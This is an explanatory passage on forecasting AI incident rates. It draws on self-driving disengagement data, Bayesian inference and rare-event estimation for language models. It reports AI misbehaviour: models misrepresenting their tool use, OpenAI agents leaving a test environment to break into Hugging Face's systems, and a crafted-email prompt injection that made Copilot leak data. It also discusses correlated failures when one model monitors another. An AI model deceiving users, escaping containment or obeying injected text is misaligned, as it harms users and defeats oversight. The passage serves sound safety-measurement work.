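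Performance can also change without a new version label. The interview agent's biggest improvement came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged release. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether someone had changed a setting outside the code repository, the supplier had updated its model under the same name, or the applicants had changed. They estimated that after about five weeks without new evaluations, the company could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest release had occurred. The estimate is loose (1 to 21 weeks) because it comes from only 14 batches.

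Systems that learn from their own experience would be even harder to forecast. Pan and colleagues propose logging a new version each time such a system keeps a change. If a system changed daily and failed twice a month, most versions would have no failures, and an analyst could not estimate a separate failure rate for each.

Some forecasts might still hold after the model changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety system prevents most of a car's failures, the overall failure rate could stay roughly constant while the car's learning-based software changes. Similarly, the rate of harmful actions that get past an AI agent's permission software might be steadier than the rate of attempts. But changing the software also changes which failures the safety system has to handle, as Zhao and colleagues point out about cars.

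### Changing users and tasks

A system can improve at everything it does and still fail more often overall. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 1,000 simple tasks and 10 in 1,000 hard ones, and 10 percent of its tasks are hard. Its overall rate is 1.9 per 1,000. A year later both rates have fallen by 20 percent, but customers trust the agent more and 30 percent of its tasks are hard:

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 8) ≈ 3.0 failures per 1,000 tasks

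The overall rate has risen by more than half. A growth model fitted to the total would forecast further deterioration, but customers mainly need to know that the agent has improved at both kinds of task.

The interview agent's users changed within a few months. Software and engineering jobs rose from 17 percent of interviews in March 2026 to 27 percent in May. Referrals supplied 79 percent of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44 percent for jobs posted in August. The recordings didn't identify the job or the applicant, so Zhang and Esposito couldn't check whether these changes affected the failure rate.

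Keeping a separate series for each type of use would solve much of the problem. The analyst could also combine the series using a fixed mix of tasks. With the original mix, the invented agent's overall rate would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, which matches its real improvement.

Forty reports a year might support a rough forecast, but splitting them into eight series of five would leave too few in each for even that. A developer also can't start a series for a use that customers haven't invented yet. When an agent gains a new tool, such as access to payments, there may be no record of the failures that the tool makes possible.

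### Attackers who adapt

An AI system can start failing more often because attackers have learned a new way to exploit it. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to customers. But a low incident count before June would have been poor evidence of the risk afterwards, when more people knew that the attack worked.

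Exposure is also harder to treat as fixed for AI systems than for cars, because a successful attack encourages people to repeat it. Attempts and the success rate can therefore rise together, whereas driving more miles doesn't make a road more dangerous. If attempts triple and each is twice as likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks rises sixfold.

Researchers have fitted growth models to an AI system under attack, but only in a laboratory. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that sorted small images into ten classes. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* describes the procedure. The team trained the classifier on 50,000 images, then used two standard methods to alter other images so that it would misclassify them. They counted its mistakes on a mix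 of clean and altered images, retrained it on that mix, and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times.

Their models gave each undiscovered failure a baseline chance h of appearing in a round. Conditions such as the strength of the attack changed that chance to

1 − (1 − h)^g

where g is above 1 if the conditions make failures easier to find and below 1 if they make them harder. With h = 0.10 and g = 2, the chance is 0.19. The team fitted the models to 90 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest. Models that included such conditions described the discovery of misclassifications more accurately than models without them.

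This usefully shows that growth models can be applied to retraining, but the task was much easier than forecasting attacks on a public product. In a run of 30 rounds, the last 10 percent is only three rounds. The researchers retrained the same classifier throughout. They also chose the attacks and recorded their strength, which real attackers don't report. The formula also assumes that endless testing would reveal a finite number of failures, but an attacker can always alter another image.

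Developers can make a forecast less distorted by separating attacks from other failures. A reliability growth model suits the other failures better, because attackers respond to a fix by looking for another way in. For attacks, a developer could test every version against the same set of known methods. That would show whether old weaknesses had returned, but it wouldn't predict whether a new method would succeed.

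### Copies that fail together

Thousands of customers may use the same model at once, so one fault can produce many reports. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 reports next year. If the reports are independent, the 95 percent range is about 80 to 120. If the forecaster instead expects five faults that each cause 20 reports, the range is about 20 to 200, because there could be as few as one fault or as many as ten.

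Treating related events as independent can also make weak evidence look strong. The interview agent's overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations around the April release. If every recording is treated as independent, there was less than a 1 percent chance of a difference that large without a real change. But anything that affected the agent in a given fortnight affected every recording in that batch. When Zhang and Esposito treated the four batches, rather than the individual recordings, as independent, the chance was 29 percent.

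Safeguards are vulnerable to the same problem if one copy of a model checks another. Suppose each copy misses a dangerous action 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 1 percent of such actions. With a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, the probability that both miss is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

At ρ = 0.5, that comes to 5.5 percent, more than five times as high. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate failure rates.

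One remedy is to count causes rather than reports. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records for their registry and merged 115 duplicates. They also count a coordinated campaign once, no matter how many copies of the malicious material appear. A developer could likewise file one report for each fault and list the number of customers affected. But someone must investigate before deciding that two failures share a cause, so recent totals would keep changing. Counting causes also leaves fewer events to fit a curve to, although the extra reports added little independent information.

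### Scoring past forecasts

A developer or regulator could publish each forecast, with an 80 percent range, before the quarter begins and check afterwards how well calibrated the ranges were. Publishing a no-change forecast too would show whether the growth model improves on it. For example, after the hypothetical change of definition, an analyst who projected the latest rate of 6 a month forward would have predicted exactly 72 reports over 12 months.

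Forecast scores accumulate slowly. Suppose a developer's 80 percent ranges contain the actual count only 60 percent of the time. A regulator would need about 29 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the problem. With quarterly reports, that would take more than seven years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. Monthly forecasts would shorten the wait to about two and a half years. Pooling scores from several developers would also help, though it could hide a developer whose forecasts were consistently poor.

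A forecaster can earn a good score by predicting the reports, which is easier than predicting the failures. The forecast of 72 would have earned a perfect score even though 48 failures went unreported. A developer that makes the forecast and also decides which events qualify for reporting could file just enough reports to match it. An auditor would therefore need to check a sample of the developer's logs as well as the score.

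## Can frequent minor failures predict rare severe ones?

Growth models can forecast disengagements a few months ahead because disengagements are common enough to fit a curve to. SB 53 and similar laws mainly concern deaths, injuries and catastrophes, which are far too rare to fit a curve to. Forecasting severe events from minor ones also requires assuming that a stable share of the minor events turn into severe ones.

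### The precursor argument

If minor events share causes with severe ones, they can serve as precursors:

severe events per year = precursors per year × share of precursors that become severe

Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 unauthorised actions a year and one of them does serious harm. If the attempts fall to 500 a year, an analyst would expect serious harm once every two years. That forecast is right only if one attempt in 1,000 still does serious harm.

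Repairs can change the share of attempts that cause serious harm. Suppose 990 of the attempts come from a fault that never causes serious harm, and the other 10 come from a fault that causes it one time in ten. If engineers fix the common fault, attempts fall by 99 percent, and an analyst using the old share would expect one serious incident a century, though there would still be one a year. Fixing the rare fault instead would reduce attempts by only 1 percent but stop the serious incidents. Testing usually reveals common faults first, so the share is likely to change just when a growth model shows the most progress.

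Nobody can estimate what share of minor failures become severe without observing some severe ones. In the invented quarterly report on a coding agent, 900 tasks included an unauthorised tool call. The call took effect in 19 of them and caused lasting damage in one. The share that took effect is known fairly well, with a 95 percent range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent. The share that caused lasting damage is much less certain and could be anywhere from one in 36,000 to one in 160, also a 95 percent range. The 900 tasks provide no information about the share that might kill someone.

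Safety researchers have argued about such ratios since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a serious injury. Later writers drew these ratios as a pyramid, and many companies concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

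Critics of the pyramid reply that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. For example, non-slip shoes prevent falls but not explosions. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refinery processes were safe.

Heinrich's claim was about similar accidents, so Texas City is evidence against careless use of the pyramid more than against precursors in general. Leaks and failed pressure alarms might have helped predict an explosion, even though sprained ankles did not. A precursor has to match the kind of severe event being forecast.

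### Disengagements and crashes

California's data allow a rough test because companies reported both disengagements and crashes. If a fixed share of disengagements led to crashes, the number of disengagements per crash would be about the same for every company and period.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the first reports, which covered the period up to November 2015. Nine of the ten crashes in that period involved Google's cars. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, extended the crash data to March 2017. Boggs and colleagues later examined a much larger set, according to the literature review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. Jäger and colleagues counted events up to February 2024 for Waymo's cars operating in San Francisco without a test driver.

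| Cars | Disengagements | Crashes | Disengagements per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, to November 2015 | 341 | 9 | 38 |
| Other companies, to November 2015 | about 2,550 | 1 | about 2,550 |
| All companies, to early 2017 | 5,326 | 26 | 205 |
| Boggs and colleagues' data | 159,840 | 124 | 1,289 |
| Waymo without a test driver, 2022 to February 2024 | 14 | 21 | 0.7 |

The ratio of crashes to disengagements was far from stable. If the other companies had crashed as often per disengagement as Google, they would have had about 67 crashes by November 2015 instead of one. They crashed once in about 36,000 miles, close to Google's rate of once in 47,000, although a single crash is weak evidence. Waymo's driverless cars had more crashes than disengagements because they had no test driver to take over. Jäger and colleagues may have overcounted those crashes, because they assumed a car was driverless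 unless its report mentioned a driver.

Disengagements and crashes also had different causes. Hardware and software failures were the most common reason for disengaging, but other drivers caused most of the crashes, often by hitting a self-driving car from behind. A company could therefore have eliminated every software fault and still had crashes. Favarò and colleagues list another vehicle's manoeuvres as the contributing factor in 22 of the 26 crashes they studied. The car was still driving itself in 16 of the 26, and the test driver had taken over beforehand in six.

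Even the takeovers that Google judged to have prevented a crash did not track its actual crashes. All 13 happened before April 2015, while Google's cars had one crash up to then and eight between April and November, none of which Dixit and colleagues considered the car's fault. The fall in averted crashes was probably good evidence that the software was improving. Testing whether averted crashes predict crashes that the car causes would require a reasonable number of crashes caused by the car, and by February 2016 there had been only one.

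Dixit and colleagues compared crashes with miles driven, but did not test whether disengagements predicted crashes. The correlation between monthly crashes and monthly miles was 0.73. For running totals it was 0.98, but that figure means little because running totals can only rise, so two of them would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated. For Google's cars alone, the monthly correlation was 0.49, which chance could plausibly explain. These results support using miles to measure exposure, but they don't show that a fleet with fewer disengagements per mile will crash less.

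Later studies mostly examined disengagements themselves. According to the same literature review, a second paper by Favarò and colleagues in 2018 described trends in how often cars disengaged and how far they drove between disengagements, and Boggs and colleagues found that disengagements depended on the maturity of the technology and on what had triggered them. Zhao and colleagues report that Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found fewer disengagements per mile as companies drove more over three years, though rates still missed the manufacturers' targets. This decline is evidence that the technology was maturing, but it doesn't show how much safer the cars had become.

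Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses, and that studying them helps engineers correct flaws before anyone is hurt. But they object to using the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety. The rate includes harmless takeovers, since drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. It also omits cases in which neither the car nor the driver notices a danger and luck prevents a crash.

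These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but a driver's behaviour changes with experience. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond to the car's alerts as miles accumulated, and attributed this to growing trust. They also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more takeovers by drivers, and suggested that drivers had lost trust in the system. The second result is less convincing because only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported the two types separately. Mercedes-Benz's cars disengaged about 900 times as often per mile as Google's, so the gap between the companies could account for much of the correlation.

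### What a clean record rules out

A forecaster can avoid the problem of unstable ratios by counting only severe events, even if the count is zero. If such events happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n units of exposure is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

If events occur at rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n units falls to 5 percent when λn reaches ln 20, or about 3. With no events in n units, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. A higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95 percent of the time.

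Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this method to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A company that drove 61.5 million miles without a fatality, the distance Waymo covered between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, would rule out only rates above about 4.9 per 100 million miles, or four and a half times the human rate.

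By Kalra and Paddock's method, a company would need about 5 billion miles of driving to show that its cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, because distinguishing between two similar rates requires many events. If its cars were that safe, the company would expect about 43 fatalities over that distance.

Testing how often a fleet has less severe crashes takes much less driving. Jäger and colleagues used crash records from human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who were mainly responsible for a crash about once every 30,829 miles. A driverless fleet could show that it matches that record by driving 92,355 miles without causing a crash. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, it would need about 510,000 miles. Jäger and colleagues couldn't set a distance for fatal crashes because they had no fatal crash rate for the human drivers.

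Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1.24 million miles and, in Jäger and colleagues' judgment, caused five crashes, up to two of them with a meaningful risk of injury. The same kind of calculation puts the rate of all crashes the cars caused below one per 118,000 miles, clearly better than the human drivers' rate. For crashes that risked injury, the bound is one per 197,000 miles, only slightly better than the human rate of one per 170,000. The evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers was therefore weaker for the more serious crashes.

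AI developers have far less exposure to count. If five frontier developers each went a year without a critical safety incident, that would be five developer-years, and the upper bound would be 3/5, or 0.6 incidents per developer per year. The data would be consistent with each developer having an incident every 20 months on average. Ruling out a rate above one incident per developer per decade would take 30 developer-years without an incident.

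Even that assumes all developers have the same rate and that their systems don't change. If a developer replaced its model every three months and each model had to be assessed separately, a quarter without incidents would rule out only rates above 12 a year. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice and report every incident.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained that, in general, some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could demonstrate their reliability. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars might eventually have one fatality per 10 billion miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would have to drive 30 billion fatality-free miles to confirm this. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in California in the last year of disengagement reports.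 At that rate, driving 30 billion miles would take more than 3,000 years.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion applies when testing is the only evidence. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as design inspections and simulator results, which they can combine with test results using Bayesian statistics. They use the other evidence to set a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it as test results arrive.

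Two analysts with different priors would reach similar answers if they had data on thousands of failures, but their answers can remain far apart if no failures have occurred. An analyst who picks a smooth curve as a prior for mathematical convenience may also be adding beliefs that nobody holds or could justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the analyst to state only a partial belief. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim for a fatality rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p. They state only their confidence θ that they have reached this goal and a lower limit on the fatality rate any car could achieve. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the test has no fatalities, that prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just worse than the human one, because, of all the rates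 worse than human, that one is the hardest to rule out.

In this case the distance needed for 95 percent confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers simplifies to

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the 95 percent target, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

| Confidence before driving that the cars are 100 times safer than humans | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
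| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two follow from the formula. A company with a strong prior belief needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while one with a weak prior belief needs almost twice the full 275 million. An engineer who is already 95 percent confident needs no driving, because the prior already assumes the conclusion.

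The prior therefore has to rest on good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest this evidence could come from a separate safety system that can stop the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. An AI developer might make a similar argument about permission software that prevents an agent from deleting a database. It is much harder to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that a model will almost never evade its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

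Once failures occur, conservative inference also requires many more miles than Kalra and Paddock's method. Suppose a company's cars had 43 fatalities and the company wanted to show that they were still 20 percent safer than human drivers. Even with 90 percent prior confidence, conservative inference would require about 79 billion miles, compared with roughly 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method.

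Updates weaken the argument too. Suppose a company with 90 percent prior confidence has driven 69 million fatality-free miles and then changes its software. If the company were certain that the new version was at least as safe, it would need no more miles. It would need about 19 million more if it were 99 percent sure, and 170 million, well over twice the original distance, if it were 80 percent sure. A company with a small doubt about an update may therefore need to drive more miles than it did in the original test, and AI developers often replace the whole model.

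Zhao and colleagues suggest that a growth model's forecast of hazardous situations could supply the prior, provided analysts had removed spurious takeovers from the logs and added the dangers that drivers missed. The forecast would also have to be calibrated at very high confidence, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at that level. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 correct forecasts in a row, each made with 99 percent confidence, to show that such forecasts are wrong no more than 1 percent of the time.

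### Extrapolating from near-failures in AI tests

A language model may refuse a prompt 999 times and comply once. A tester can repeat each prompt many times to measure how close it comes to causing a failure, which isn't possible with cars. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these measurements to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a deployment much larger than the test.

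They start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten riskiest prompts, fit a straight line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to rarer prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is

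| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on the average prompt.

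If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, 2 percent could mean 0.2 or 20 percent. Such a forecast is still useful to a developer who sees no failures in testing and would otherwise assume there will be none in use. But the deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular product receives billions of prompts. The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

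Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a forecast can be badly wrong when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, but ten billion real prompts will include about 100. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't account for the rare kind.

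They also tried the method on real conversations marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further than this, so the accuracy of their forecasts may not carry over to the prompts that people actually write.

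Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure, because a model might lower its score without becoming safer.

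*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the underlying probabilities by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Such methods are needed because asking a question once can miss a rare harmful answer. In one test, a small Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

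Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk among questions they had held back. This was a fairly easy test. They had reworded each of 309 questions 25 times and divided the results at random, so most of the held-back questions were probably new wordings of ones already tested. A harmless-looking change in wording could still alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, but the test doesn't show that the method can predict the risk from a new kind of request.

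Their method requires access to the model's weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate their samples on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, so they don't need to build an altered model. This method still uses signals from inside the model, so an outsider with only a chat window couldn't apply it either. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) offer more estimation tools for the same reason, which is that events too unlikely to appear in testing will occur when enough people use a model.

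### Predicting failure rates before release

OpenAI has tested forecasts of how often a model will misbehave against what happened after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often it misbehaved in 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools, and compared those rates with the rates in real use.

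For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Those two figures cover only the disallowed content that both methods measured. Across all the behaviours, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation did better for most behaviours that changed a lot and worse for most that hardly changed. In its largest miss, it predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.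 They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Simulating tools realistically remains difficult, because a tool's results can depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation.

These forecasts cover fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10 percent, yet a product with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

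### What incident reports would have to add

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs a measure of how close the model came to failing on each prompt, including the prompts that didn't cause a failure. The forecaster also needs a representative sample of how people will use the model, an estimate of how much they will use it, and enough access to run the model thousands of times. A report on an individual incident provides none of these. Even a thousand such reports would not show how many similar situations ended safely, or how close those situations came to failure.

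A harmful answer also doesn't by itself cause the injuries and damage that most critical safety incidents involve. Someone has to act on the answer, obtain materials and avoid being stopped. Tests on the model can't measure those steps, so even a perfect forecast of harmful answers wouldn't show what share of them would lead to severe harm.

Incident reports can help with the problem that Schwarzer and Niekum identified by alerting developers to kinds of situations that their tests missed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, developers learned that an agent told to find security flaws might leave its test environment to do so. They can now build thousands of variations of that task, measure how close each new model comes to leaving, and extrapolate from the closest cases. Developers could start that work with just one detailed report.
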